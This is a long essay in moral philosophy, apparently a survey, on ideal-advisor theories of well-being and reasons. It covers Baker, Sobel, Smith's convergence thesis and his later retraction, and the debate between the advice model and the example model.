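We also have reason to doubt that the advisor *should* see every life as its owner sees it. A person addicted to heroin may think that nothing else is worth having. If the advisor felt that craving at full strength, it would become a worse judge of the addict's life. Perhaps it only needs to know how strong the craving would be, and can evaluate the life by what the person cares about now. This is close to Sidgwick's solution, and it makes the advisor's task much easier, since one self can know facts about shyness and sociability without having both traits. The drawback is that the advisor then compares all lives by the person's present concerns, even lives in which the person would have learned to care about something else.

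### Deliberating with complete knowledge

Even if one self could hold all this knowledge, it might be unable to decide anything. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues this against theories on which a person has most reason to do whatever their omniscient, perfectly rational counterpart would do or advise. His main target is Michael Smith. The argument has three premises:

1. A perfectly rational agent who knows that she will do something cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
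2. Any perfectly rational agent can deliberate about at least one possible action.
3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible action, whether she will do it.

It follows that no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient. The first premise rests on the idea that it is pointless to deliberate about a question one has already answered.

Baker concedes that the first premise is too strong, because people often know what they are going to do by deciding to do it. Someone who decides to mow the lawn thereby knows that she will mow it. He therefore restricts the premise to knowledge from sources other than the decision itself, such as brain scans, psychological laws or an oracle. If an infallible oracle tells a woman that she is going to mow the lawn, she has nothing left to decide. An omniscient agent has this sort of knowledge about everything she will do.

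Someone might object that we can know things without being certain of them. A writer may know from experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline, yet sensibly consider whether to finish it, because this time the thinking might have an effect. Baker accepts the objection and replaces knowledge with certainty in the first and third premises. He argues that an omniscient agent would be certain of every truth. She knows she is omniscient, so she knows that any evidence against her beliefs is misleading. Small doubts would also add up. If she gave each of 5,000 independent truths a probability of 0.999, her probability for all of them together would be below one per cent, which is too low for knowledge.

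Baker thinks Smith cannot avoid the problem of foreknowledge by letting the ideal self know everything except what it is going to do. Smith needs his ideal agents to have all the *relevant* facts, and he can't define relevance in terms of reasons, because he uses ideal agents to explain reasons. In his 1994 account, a fact is relevant if learning it would affect what the agent is disposed to do. Foreknowledge of one's own actions meets that test, since it can make a person unresponsive to every other consideration.

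The philosopher David Hunt objects that arguments of this kind treat rational people as fatalists. Believing that I will do something does not commit me to thinking that I could do nothing else. Baker agrees that the intuition about pointlessness is not enough to answer Hunt. He tries to show, from fairly weak constraints on belief and intention, that an omniscient and perfectly rational agent would have to reason as a fatalist does.

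Baker leaves open whether a version of the argument would work against Railton's account of a person's good, but that account seems less vulnerable to it. The account depends only on what A-plus would want to want in A's place, so A-plus does not have to choose any action of its own, and people want many things they have never deliberated about. The argument is more serious for theories in which the ideal self must reach its advice by reasoning about what to do.

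### When there are several ideal selves

Sobel has another objection, which applies even if full information is possible. People's outlooks change over time, so a woman's ideal self at twenty may differ from her ideal self at fifty, and we need to know which of them to consult. Choosing one moment seems arbitrary. We also cannot assume that all her ideal selves would agree, because that is a substantial claim about human psychology that needs a defence.

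A person may even have several ideal selves at a single moment if, as Railton feared, the order in which they learn things affects the final result. Each discovery can change a person's desires, which then affect how they respond to the next one. Most people's desires also conflict from the start. Someone who wants both adventure and security can know everything about the world without knowing how much of one to give up for the other.

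Bridget, a hypothetical school-leaver, could become a nurse, a farmer or a cellist. We can idealise her in three ways that differ only in which life she gets to know first. All three ideal selves end up with the same information and reason without error. The self that learns about nursing first cares most about being needed, so it ranks nursing first and farming second, because people have to eat. The self that learns about farming first cares most about independence, so it ranks farming first and music second, because a musician has more freedom than a nurse who works shifts. The self that learns about the cello first cares most about practising difficult skills in company, so it ranks music first and nursing second, because a farmer works alone.

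| Life learned first | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nursing | Farming | Music |
| Farmer | Farming | Music | Nursing |
| Cellist | Music | Nursing | Farming |

Suppose Bridget's good is whatever most of her three ideal selves prefer. Two prefer nursing to farming, two prefer farming to music, and two prefer music to nursing. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each self's own ranking is consistent. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered that voting can have this result.

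Other voting rules do no better. Counting first places produces a tie, since each career has one. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second also produces a tie, with three points each. Holding two votes in succession does produce a winner, but it is always the career left out of the first vote, and Bridget's good should not depend on the order of the votes. If nursing faces farming first, nursing wins and then loses to music. If farming faces music first, farming wins and then loses to nursing.

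We could avoid majority circles if the careers lay along a single line, say from safest to riskiest, and each self liked a career less the further it was from that self's favourite point. Then no self would put the middle career last. In Bridget's case every career comes last for some self, so no such line exists.

It might help to ask the ideal selves *how much* they prefer one career to another. If the cellist's preference for music is very strong and the others' preferences are slight, perhaps Bridget should play the cello. But adding up the strengths of their preferences requires a common scale, and the three selves have different standards of what matters. In a footnote, Rosati cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's defence of a nineteenth-century view, shared by Sidgwick, that comparing utilities is as much of a problem within one person as between people.

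### Three ways to manage without a single perfect self

One response is to limit the improvements made to the advisor. A man about to drink petrol needs to learn only one fact, and his advisor doesn't need to have lived many lives to tell him. Gwern quotes Murphy's suggestion that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms, though Murphy goes further and rejects hypothetical desires altogether. For Bridget, we might imagine a self that has spent a month in each career. Such a self could certainly exist, and we could roughly guess what it would want.

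This works well for drinks but less well for careers. Any limit on information needs a justification, and a month seems no easier to justify than a year. Don Loeb objected that limiting the advisor to the science of the day makes what is good for people depend implausibly on when they live. We could stop adding information once more of it wouldn't change the answer, but then full information sets the standard, and Sobel's problems return. The order of the three months could also matter as much as the order of the three lives.

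Stephen Campbell's 2006 master's thesis, also in Gwern's survey, lowers the requirements in another way. Campbell's advisor compares lives two at a time, using a points system to handle ties and circular rankings, and its final ranking has to be accurate but not perfectly precise. He points out that we often accept rough comparisons, even between flavours of ice cream. This is reasonable when one life is clearly better than another, but it does not help Bridget, whose selves rank her careers precisely and whose careers still tie if we award points for places in those rankings.

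Bridget's actual self might choose which ideal self to trust, and what that self wanted for her would then be what is good for her. Her choice can't reintroduce the mistake about the petrol, because every ideal self she could choose already knows what is in the bottle. She is also more likely to care about the advice of a self she has chosen than about the result of a complicated vote. Many people already do something similar when they turn down a job because they don't want to become the sort of person who succeeds in it.

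The obvious objection is that we introduced ideal selves because we did not trust Bridget's judgement. If she picks the cellist because she once saw a film about one, her ignorance has decided the matter. We could suppose that she fully understands all three selves before choosing, but a Bridget who understands them is already improved, and there may be several ways of improving her. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* similarly objects that if we use a person's preferences as a tie-breaker to decide which of two things is better for them, we still have to say *which* of their preferences decides. Bridget may trust the cellist at twenty and the nurse at thirty. Automatically picking the ideal self most like her present self would not help, because this favours the desires we set out to correct, and there is no obvious way to measure the likeness.

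A defender can accept that Bridget's choice is not a discovery. If all three selves are free of error, there was no further fact for her to get wrong, and her choice partly settles who she will be. After three years of nursing school, she will also have skills, friends and commitments that any ideal self derived from her then will take into account. This is a plausible account of how people choose between good lives, but it gives up the idea that an ideal self could have told Bridget at eighteen which career was best for her.

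One option is to accept that some lives have no ranking, and to say that one life is better for Bridget than another only if all her ideal selves prefer it. This rule cannot rank lives in a circle. If all of them prefer nursing to debt collecting, and debt collecting to begging, then all of them prefer nursing to begging. Bridget would be mistaken to take up begging, but not to choose any of her three careers. One of Gwern's commenters defends this view with a comparison to baldness. Just as a good definition of "bald" should not draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by one hair, a good definition of well-being need not rank every pair of lives.

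Bridget's two careers are unranked rather than tied. If nursing and farming were exactly equally good for her, a small pay rise for nurses would make nursing better. But the self that started on the farm would still prefer farming after the rise. Railton accepts ties, and could presumably accept unranked careers too.

Of the three replies, this one best preserves the definition. It gives no answer about some of the most important choices people make, though that may be correct if there is nothing further to know. Its main weakness is that it gives every ideal self a veto. If one strange course of learning would leave Bridget with a passion for begging, we can no longer say that nursing is better for her than begging. Requiring only near-unanimity would remove the veto, but then circular preferences can return. With ten careers and ten ideal selves, the preferences can form a full circle with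 nine of the ten selves in favour at each step.

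## Smith's 1994 advisor: coherent desires and agreement among all rational agents

Bridget's three ideal selves could disagree about her career without any of them having made a mistake. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that a fully rational ideal self must not only have full information and skill in choosing means, but also make its desires coherent. He thought that all agents who did this properly would come to want the same things done in any given circumstances. Philosophers call this agreement *convergence*. Smith held that without it, nobody would have a normative reason to do anything. He has since withdrawn his argument that convergence would occur.

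### The moral problem

The book's title refers to a conflict between three claims that each seem plausible:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs about objective matters, on which people can be right or wrong.
2. A rational person who judges that an act is right has some motivation to do it.
3. Motivation requires a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires have no necessary connection. (This is David Hume's view of motivation.)

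Suppose Ruth judges that she ought to visit her uncle in hospital. The first claim implies that her judgement is a belief about a matter of fact. The third implies that she could have this belief without any desire to go, however rational she was. The second rules that out. Many philosophers resolve the conflict by rejecting one of the claims. Non-cognitivists, for example, reject the first and say that moral judgements express desires or similar attitudes. Smith still regards the conflict as the central problem about the nature of morality in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024).

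Smith keeps all three claims by giving much the same answer as in the 1989 symposium. Ruth believes that if she were fully rational, she would want her actual self to visit her uncle. (Smith treats the ideal self as an advisor, not as an exemplar for Ruth to copy.) Her belief is not a desire, so Smith preserves Hume's distinction. But it would be incoherent for Ruth to hold this belief and have no desire to visit her uncle. If she is rational, she will either acquire the desire or give up the belief. Rationality does not require one rather than the other, because her belief about her ideal self may be false.

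This does not yet make morality objective. If Ruth and her cousin are in exactly similar circumstances, but her ideal self would want her to visit and his would want him to stay at home, there is no single answer to what someone in those circumstances should do. Whether their ideal selves could disagree in this way depends on what Smith means by "fully rational".

### What full rationality requires

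Smith starts from Williams's account of deliberation. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, quotes the three conditions Smith finds in it: the agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true beliefs, and deliberates correctly. The conditions on belief require truth, not just a sensible use of the evidence. For example, it is reasonable to leave a building when the fire alarm goes off even if there is no fire, but a fully rational self would have known there was no fire.

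Correct deliberation includes finding the means to one's ends, imagining one's options properly, and working out what would satisfy a vague desire, such as the desire for an entertaining evening. Smith adds that a person should desire a means in proportion to how much they want the end and how confident they are that the means will work. He interprets the requirement to imagine things vividly as a kind of coherence. Suppose a man is delighted whenever he imagines living by the sea for its own sake, but has no tendency to do anything that would get him there. Being pleased by a prospect and being disposed to bring it about are both part of wanting it, so his feelings do not fit his motives.

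Smith adds two conditions to Williams's list. A fully rational agent does not suffer from depression, apathy or any other physical or emotional disturbance. Its desires are also "systematically justifiable", meaning they form the most unified and coherent set possible. Because its desires must be coherent, Smith's ideal self can criticise desires that Railton's would leave alone.

### Revising desires for coherence

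Smith models this kind of revision on what John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*, in which people compare their general moral principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise both until they fit. Smith thinks people can revise their intrinsic desires in a similar way. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's article *Internal Reasons* (1995), quotes his suggestion that people ask whether adding a more general desire would justify the specific desires they already have. If the enlarged set is more coherent and unified, they may properly think it rationally preferable.

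Suppose Ruth wants her brother not to be lonely, and wants the same for her old teacher and for the widower next door, each for its own sake. She also wants Martin, a colleague who irritates her, to go on eating lunch by himself. Her first three desires would make more sense together if she wanted people in general not to be lonely. If she adds this desire, she will also want company for strangers she has never thought about. Her wish about Martin will then conflict with the general desire, and nothing else she wants supports it, so she can make her desires more coherent by giving it up. Reasoning will then have changed what she ultimately wants, even though she has learned no new fact about loneliness or about Martin.

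Railton's A-plus has full information and never errs in choosing means, but Railton does not require its ultimate goals to justify one another. If no amount of information would spoil Ruth's pleasure in Martin's lonely lunches, her A-plus could still want them. Railton can tolerate this because his theory is about what is good *for* Ruth, and he accepts that repugnant things may be good for some people. But Smith is defining what Ruth has reason to do, and he wants this to include her moral reasons. He therefore needs a way to criticise intrinsic desires that survive full information.

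But coherence does not require Ruth to care about strangers. She could instead add the desire that people *she is fond of* not be lonely. This would unify the same three desires just as well, and she could still enjoy Martin's lunches. Overton argues more generally that many sets of desires may improve equally on a person's present set, so reason does not require moving to any particular one. He also asks why people should want to justify all their desires systematically.

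In *Internal Reasons*, Smith answers that the task includes arriving at the same desires as other rational creatures who undertake it. So Ruth has to find desires that she could justify to any rational agent, including Martin. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, traces this idea to Rawls and Christine Korsgaard. They conceive of reasoning as a public exchange of reasons, in which other people's complaints can lead someone to revise their ends as well as their means.

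This gives Ruth grounds for preferring the wider desire, but only if rational agents would agree on it. Convergence is therefore part of Smith's standard for having made desires coherent correctly, as well as a result he hoped coherence would produce.

### What rational agents would agree on

People can like different things and still converge in Smith's sense. Smith prefers beer to wine, and he counts such preferences as part of a person's circumstances. He and a wine drinker can both accept that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the bar that serves good wine. Sobel, who rejects Smith's theory, considers this room for different tastes a clear virtue of the theory.

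If Smith treated *every* desire as part of the circumstances, rational agents could easily converge by agreeing that people should do whatever they want most. To show what else Smith needs, Sobel borrows Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in a situation in which he likes it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an *ideal*, because he wants himself not to be cruel even in a situation in which he would want to be. Fully rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and would then have to share the same ideals.

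Sobel points out that this agreement must extend well beyond morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they one day stop caring about fashion, but they don't think others are unreasonable for dressing badly. Full agreement would have to eliminate such personal ideals.

Two people can have the same desire in two senses. If Adam and Bob both want Adam to have the larger slice of cake, they want the same outcome. If each wants the larger slice for himself, they want incompatible outcomes, but their desires have the same *de se* content, meaning that each man's desire is about himself as himself. Sobel takes Smith to mean agreement in this second sense.

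Howard argues that Smith's view conflicts with parents' special reasons to save their own children. In an example from *The Moral Problem*, a man on a beach can swim left to save two strangers from drowning or right to save one child. He swims right and says that the child is his. Smith accepts that this can be a normative reason. Howard then imagines two parents, each with a drowning child, and a life preserver that can save only one of the children. Each parent has a special reason to use it to save their own child. But Smith also holds that people have reason to do what is desirable, and that what is desirable does not vary from person to person. It would follow that saving each child is more desirable than saving the other. If saving either child is equally desirable, there is no contradiction, but neither parent has a special reason to save their own.

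In later work, Smith suggests that the desirability of an outcome could depend on whose point of view we take. Howard doubts that value of this kind would give people reasons to *act*. He suggests that the object of agreement should instead be an aim, such as "that my child be saved", which is worth having from everybody's point of view although only the parent can have it. He distinguishes aims more finely than events. Suppose a trick of the light makes one drowning child look like two, and a father thinks one is his and the other is a stranger's. A single rescue would achieve both the aim of saving his own child and the aim of saving the stranger's, but the first is more worthy of his desire.

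Howard's proposal would let fully rational agents agree about what parents have reason to do. But the ideal advisors of the parents on the beach could agree about every reason in the case and still tell each parent to grab the life preserver. So even complete agreement about reasons would leave some conflicts between people unresolved.

### Why Smith thought reasons depend on convergence

Sobel reports Smith's two main arguments. One is that people can agree and disagree about reasons. If Ruth's and Martin's different desires gave "reason" a different meaning for each of them, they would be talking past each other. Howard compares this to politeness. Two people with different codes of etiquette may seem to disagree about whether someone was rude, when each is right by their own code.

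Smith's other argument concerns arbitrariness. Suppose two people deliberated perfectly and ended up with different desires only because they began with different ones. Smith thought that a person's initial desires are entirely arbitrary, and that something arbitrary cannot justify their actions.

*Moral rationalism* underlies both arguments. Smith thinks that ordinary moral thought involves *categorical* reasons, which people have regardless of what they happen to want. For example, a torturer has a reason to stop even if he enjoys torturing people. If all agents would come to share a desire on becoming fully rational, whatever desires they started with, the reasons based on that desire would be categorical too.

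Smith requires agreement among all *possible* fully rational agents, because agreement among actual people would not be enough. He asks us to imagine that everyone who exists wants only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. Their ideal selves would agree, but only because of how people happened to be. If everyone had wanted something else, their ideal selves would have agreed on that, and the moral facts would have been different. Sobel adds that if agreement among actual people were sufficient, we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters.

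In *Internal Reasons*, Smith accepts that if there is no such agreement among all rational agents, there may be no reasons for action at all. Sobel finds that hard to take seriously. It would mean that a person has no reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream they like over one they find disgusting, because some possible agent has different ideals. He suggests that Smith should at least consider reasons one at a time, so that disagreement about one matter would not eliminate reasons in other matters. But Sobel rejects this version too, because he thinks that liking chocolate ice cream better than vanilla is enough to give him a reason to choose it.

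### Could reasons exist without agreement?

Sobel replies that the argument from disagreement ignores an obvious subject that both people can be talking about. On the Humean view, a person's reasons depend on intrinsic desires that reason does not dictate. Ruth and Martin can still argue about what *Ruth* has reason to do. They disagree about what she would want after proper deliberation, and either of them can be wrong, as they could be about how red wine affects her body. A Humean may have to give up reasons that apply to every rational agent as such, but not reasons altogether.

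Sobel says that Smith has assumed what he needs to prove about arbitrariness. Preferring chocolate is rationally optional, but someone who prefers it has a reason to order it. Humeans think that all reasons ultimately depend on desires like this one, and Smith has not shown that their view is confused.

Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, makes a similar point about love. Reason doesn't require Romeo to love Juliet, and learning this will not make him care about her any less. Lenman also thinks we can distinguish morality from mere taste without appealing to reason. He would not mind if a medicine made him lose his taste for Coca-Cola, but he would mind very much if it made him lose his aversion to betraying his friends. This is because he condemns betrayal even in a future self who no longer minds it.

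Smith had already considered this way of drawing the distinction in his 1989 contribution, and he thought it still made our attitudes look arbitrary. A man who loves justice and the version of himself who does not would dislike each other. To Smith, each attitude looks peculiar beside the other unless one of the two men has a justification. Lenman replies that any outlook seems strange to someone whose own is different enough. People can justify their interest in justice by appealing to other things they value, and he doesn't see why the justification must also satisfy someone who values none of them.

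Lenman's reply persuasively explains how we can take our values seriously. It does not give Smith the categorical reasons he wanted, but Lenman thinks we can do without them. He says that a scalp hunter may have reasons for his plans, given what he cares about, and that we can still call those reasons morally bad.

### Would rational agents agree?

Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Disputes that once seemed as deadlocked as today's have ended, partly through argument. Smith thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but can be discovered by reasoning. He expected further progress as religious belief declined and critical thinking improved.

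Sobel replies that moral agreement often has other causes. Some arguments succeeded despite factual and logical errors. Others succeeded because the people who would have objected couldn't, or because everyone had the same upbringing and moral vocabulary. A great deal of past agreement relied on religious authority, so Smith can't easily count it as evidence of what people would conclude without religion. Smith needs examples of people from radically different cultures who came to agree because they had heard accurate and well-reasoned arguments. Even these would only be examples of agreement among human beings, while his claim covers every possible agent.

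Lenman tests the claim on Daleks, the aliens from the BBC series *Doctor Who*, who care most about conquering territory and exterminating everyone who is not a Dalek. They pursue these goals with great ingenuity. He thinks it highly implausible that being rational would be enough for someone to be moved by the charge "He is malignant!"

He presents Smith with a dilemma. If rationality is little more than consistency, it is unlikely to lead a Dalek to morality. If "rational" means more than that, Smith may be able to exclude the Dalek, but only by including a good deal of morality in the definition. Perhaps only people with a good upbringing would then count as rational, and it would be unsurprising that rational people care about morality.

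Smith's requirement of coherence does not obviously help. Ruth unified her desires by adding a more general one, and a Dalek could do the same. A general desire to exterminate everyone else would unify its desires to exterminate humans and any other species it met. Its desires might well be more coherent than Ruth's, since she cares about many things that conflict. Smith could reply that a fully rational Dalek would have to listen to arguments against extermination, but those arguments could change what it wanted only if it accepted their premises.

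### Shinger and Shcanlon

Smith now accepts much of this criticism. He agrees that people can have very different intrinsic desires even when each person's desires are general, unified and coherent. Full knowledge of means to ends does not guarantee agreement either. In 1994 he relied instead on people's beliefs about what is desirable. As people argued, they would give up unsupported beliefs, and their desires would change to fit their new beliefs. Fully rational agents would eventually have the same beliefs about what is desirable, and so the same intrinsic desires.

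Smith credits Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) with identifying a serious problem in this reasoning. Reflective equilibrium makes a person's beliefs fit together, but the conclusions are only as credible as the premises. Smith calls this the "garbage-in, garbage-out problem". Someone who begins with absurd moral convictions could arrange them into a perfectly coherent system. An ideal reasoner therefore has to start from credible premises.

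To show why this is difficult, Smith invents two philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent at their work. Each carefully considers the other's premises and rejects them for reasons he finds satisfactory. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and wants what is desirable according to utilitarianism. Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who thinks that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another, and his desires change accordingly. Neither regards the other as being as reliable a judge as himself.

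At most one of them can be an ideal reasoner, if ideal reasoners must agree. It is tempting to choose the one whose premises lead to knowledge of what is really desirable. But on Smith's 1994 theory, a thing is desirable only if all ideal reasoners would want it. The explanation therefore runs in a circle:

- What is desirable depends on what ideal reasoners would want.
- Who counts as an ideal reasoner depends on which premises are credible.
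- Which premises are credible depends on what is desirable.

This is worse than not knowing whether Singer or Scanlon is right. Smith was trying to prove that there are moral facts by showing that ideal reasoners would agree, so he could not use those facts to decide who the ideal reasoners were.

Smith had noticed the problem when he wrote the book. He answered that reasoners with bad premises were guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he failed to explain either fault without presupposing which desires ideal reasoners would share. Shcanlon is not arrogant simply because he keeps disagreeing with Shinger. He might be arrogant if he should have given way, but that seems to depend on whether Shinger's premises are better than his.

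Smith concludes that the book's attempt to show that anything is intrinsically desirable is "a failure". He has not abandoned moral rationalism, but he recognises that this is awkward. If morality requires all possible rational agents to agree, and there is no good argument that they would, that suggests that moral rationalism is false. He says it is no surprise that some readers took the book to support an *error theory*, the view that moral judgements are about facts that do not exist.

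He has also changed his mind about how much agreement reasons require. He now thinks he was wrong to insist that non-moral reasons must not be arbitrary. People can decide how to live based on whatever desires they happen to have, and even ideal agents may choose very different lives. This concedes Sobel's point about ice cream and lets Romeo have reasons that depend on his love for Juliet. Smith still wants a necessary convergence for moral reasons, but he now claims it only for a few desires about other agents, and he argues for it from what makes something a good agent.

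## Why the ideal self advises rather than sets an example

Smith has changed his mind about how far ideal selves would agree, but not about how their wishes bear on what the rest of us have reason to do. The subtitle of *The Modal Conception of Ideal Rational Agents* includes the words "Advisors not Exemplars". Smith explains this contrast in *Ethics and the A Priori* by distinguishing two models. On the *example model*, a person has reason to do what their ideal self would want to do in its own, ideal situation, so the ideal self is an *exemplar* to copy. On the *advice model*, a person has reason to do what their ideal self would want *them* to do in their actual, less than ideal situation.

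The models often agree, as they would about the glass of bleach. They come apart when the actual self's faults affect what will happen.

### Where copying goes wrong

Smith's best-known case, which he adapts from the philosopher Gary Watson, is about a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. She is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. Her ideal self would stay calm, walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she would lose control and hit him. Her ideal self knows this, so it wants her to leave the court and calm down.

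The ideal self presumably prefers a handshake to a silent exit, and a silent exit to an assault. The ideal self would walk over and shake hands, but if the actual player walked over, she would commit the assault. Since she can copy the walk but not the handshake, trying to follow the example would turn out worse than leaving silently.

Philip Pettit and Smith say in a joint paper that she has "no reason at all" to shake hands. Sušnik (2017) argues in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances* that she still has the reason, and that her anger is an obstacle to acting on it. She can still deliberate but is failing to do so. If counting to ten would calm her down, and she would do it, her ideal self should surely want her to count to ten and then shake hands. The case is harder if she could count to ten but won't. Advising the handshake would then be dangerous, but denying that she has any reason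 for it seems to let her off because of her own bad temper. It is more plausible that the handshake has something in its favour but that she should leave, given what she will do if she walks over.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith adds a case in which the actual self *can* do what the exemplar does, but only at a cost. A man wants just one thing, to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Eating an apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than eating a chocolate, but the chocolate is so tempting that he wants it more. He can get himself to eat the apple by exercising self-control, which is painful. (Elsewhere in the article Smith imagines someone who exercises self-control by pinching himself until the pain brings his desires into line.)

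Smith gives no figures, but suppose the chocolate would bring ten units of pleasure in total and the apple fifteen. The ideal self feels no temptation, so it eats the apple and enjoys all fifteen. If the actual man ate the apple, he would get fifteen units minus the pain of self-control.

| Pain of self-control | Apple, after the pain | Chocolate | What the ideal self would eat | What it wants the man to eat |
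|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 10 | Apple | Apple |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | Apple | Either |
| 8 | 7 | 10 | Apple | Chocolate |

The exemplar eats the apple in every row because self-control causes it no pain. The advisor wants what is best for the man overall, so it changes its advice once self-control would cause him more than five units of pain.

This implies, awkwardly, that the harder the man finds it to resist chocolate, the more reason he has to give in, and that he could make giving in reasonable by indulging himself for years. But his ideal self would have objected to the years of indulgence. It would also count any later benefit of resisting today, so it would still want him to eat the apple if resisting the chocolate caused him eight units of pain now but prevented ten over the next month.

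### The conditional fallacy

Philosophers often explain how things are by saying what would happen if some condition were met. The *conditional fallacy* is to overlook that meeting the condition might change the facts they want to explain. Shope (1978) named the mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* and found it in many places, including John Rawls's definition of "good".

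One objection to the example model is that it misses reasons a person has only because they are not ideal. Suppose someone who keeps making logical mistakes has the chance to take a logic course. They clearly have a reason to take it, but their ideal self has no wish to, because it never makes logical mistakes. The reason disappears when we imagine the person as ideal. Sobel calls reasons like this *fragile*.

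Asking what the ideal self would do in the actual self's circumstances does not help, because those circumstances may include reasoning badly, and the ideal self would no longer be ideal if it reasoned badly.

Smith avoids this difficulty by letting the ideal self stay ideal and asking what it wants the actual self to do. Railton asks A-plus a similar question, so Lonnie-Plus can want Lonnie to drink clear liquids without being thirsty himself. Robertson (2003) reports in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* that Sobel thinks a change like Railton's avoids the difficulty. Nicholas Southwood has also used the advice model to explain how agreements between idealised people could bear on actual people.

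Railton's formula still has a weakness that Smith's lacks. It concerns what A-plus wants A to *want*, and wanting something can have effects of its own. Suppose an insomniac falls asleep soonest when he wants to stay awake. His A-plus knows that he needs sleep, so it would want him to want to stay awake. It doesn't follow that staying awake is good for him. Smith's formula works better here because it concerns what he should do, and he does have a reason to try to stay awake, since trying will help him fall asleep. To find what is good for him, we should ask what A-plus wants him to *have*, which is sleep.

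What advisors want can also differ from what they say. The philosopher Eric Wiland describes a therapist who tells a couple to abstain from sex because she expects this to make them have more of it. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the therapist is treating the couple by manipulating them, not really advising them. On her view, the wishes that matter are those the ideal self would express in sincere advice addressed to the person's reason.

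The advisor also has to know which of the actual self's desires to accept as part of the situation. Richard Hare, whom Sušnik quotes, raised this question about imagining oneself in another person's shoes, asking whether the other person's likes and dislikes are "part of the shoes or not". A craving for pickles seems to be part of them, since it gives someone a reason to eat pickles, but a desire to drink from a bottle that turns out to contain petrol doesn't give someone a reason to drink from it.

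Tubert answers that the advisor should hold fixed a person's *unmotivated* desires, which do not depend on any other desire. For example, someone might wake up wanting to spend the day at the beach. If they then want to catch the number 5 bus because they think it goes there, this desire is *motivated*, and the advisor can correct it if the bus goes somewhere else. The desire to drink from the bottle of petrol is also motivated, so the advisor can correct it too.

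The distinction works well for the bus and bottle examples. It is less helpful for Smith, who thinks that reason can also count against desires that are not based on anything else, such as Ruth's wish that Martin keep eating alone. Holding a desire fixed also cannot mean wanting the person to satisfy it. The squash player's urge to hit her opponent may be unmotivated, but her ideal self treats it as a danger to plan around.

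### Advice that could never move the person

Williams thought that normative reasons must be able to explain actions, so if someone has a reason to do something, it must be possible for them to do it *for that reason*. This is part of what he meant by calling reasons internal. The example model preserves a connection with motivation, because the ideal self is motivated to do the act. On the advice model, the squash player's ideal self wants *her* to leave the court, but it has no need to leave a court itself, and she may not want to leave either. Robert Johnson, whom Tubert quotes, therefore objects that the advice model connects reasons with advice rather than with anybody's motivation to act.

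Sušnik recounts Johnson's most difficult case, in which a man wakes up convinced that he is James Bond. His ideal self would want him to get psychiatric help, but it has no delusion and so no reason to seek help for itself. The man cannot see that anything is wrong with him, so the delusion cannot be his reason for going to hospital, even if something else brings him there.

Johnson concludes that we should go back to the example model. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, would rather give up Williams's requirement, which he argues is hard to state in a way that supports Williams. If a consideration only has to be able to move the person in some possible world, almost any consideration meets the requirement. Radical brain surgery might make someone want to count blades of grass, but that doesn't give them a reason to count any now. If the consideration has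 to be able to move them after sound deliberation, the requirement just restates Williams's theory and so can't be an argument for it. Sobel thinks a person's reasons can still depend on their desires even if some of those reasons could never move them.

Tubert tries to keep both the advisor and the requirement. In her version, a consideration gives someone a reason to act only if it could move them to act in their present circumstances, which include their abilities and their unmotivated desires. This rules out the brain surgery. It also gives the right result for the squash player, at least if she could notice that she is about to hit someone and leave because of that, whether or not she actually does.

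The man who thinks he is Bond is more of a problem. Tubert argues that if an advisor has to consider that the squash player can't control herself, it also has to consider which reasons a person can recognise, and so it will not advise people to act on reasons they cannot see. She cites Williams's remark that "I cannot" acts as a stopper to advice. Sušnik, who defends Williams's theory without using an ideal advisor, accepts that the man in Johnson's case has no reason to see a psychiatrist if he has no way of discovering his mistake. He may have a reason if he still has enough true beliefs about his past to start doubting that he is Bond.

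But the man may be unable to go to hospital for one reason and still be able to go for another. He could walk there if a friend told him that a secret briefing was about to start in the psychiatric ward. His ideal self knows this, and would surely want him to go. Tubert can reply that this wish isn't sincere advice because it doesn't address his reason. That is consistent, but it relies heavily on the difference between advising and wanting, and Smith's formula mentions only what the ideal self *wants*. If we keep to Smith's wording, Johnson and Sobel are right that some of the reasons it yields could never move the person who has them.

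Pettit and Smith accept this result. They call such reasons external and reserve "internal" for reasons the person has the capacity to recognise and respond to. The result is even less of a problem for Railton, who uses the advisor to explain what is good for people, because treatment can be good for the man whether or not he could ever see why.

### Advice whose grounds the ideal self cannot convey

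In another of Sobel's examples, the people who would benefit from an experience never seem to have a motive to seek it. The experience is a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once but have no desire to try again. Anyone who knows the taste would recommend it to a past self who had not tried it. But nobody can appreciate it until they have tried it, and by then they have no reason to try it again. Tubert replies that people can be convinced without having the experience, for example by a friend they trust. Shemmer is much less confident that an ideal self could convince the actual self in this way.

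Shemmer's argument begins with a man who is about to drink bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, because he thinks it is gin. His ideal self, A-plus, knows what the drink is and so wants him to want not to drink it. If the man's beliefs stay the same, his desire would have to change for no reason he could understand, and Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable to wish such a "psychological rift" on anyone in an ordinary case like this. If A-plus instead imagines that the man knows everything A-plus knows, it is no longer advising the actual man but another A-plus.

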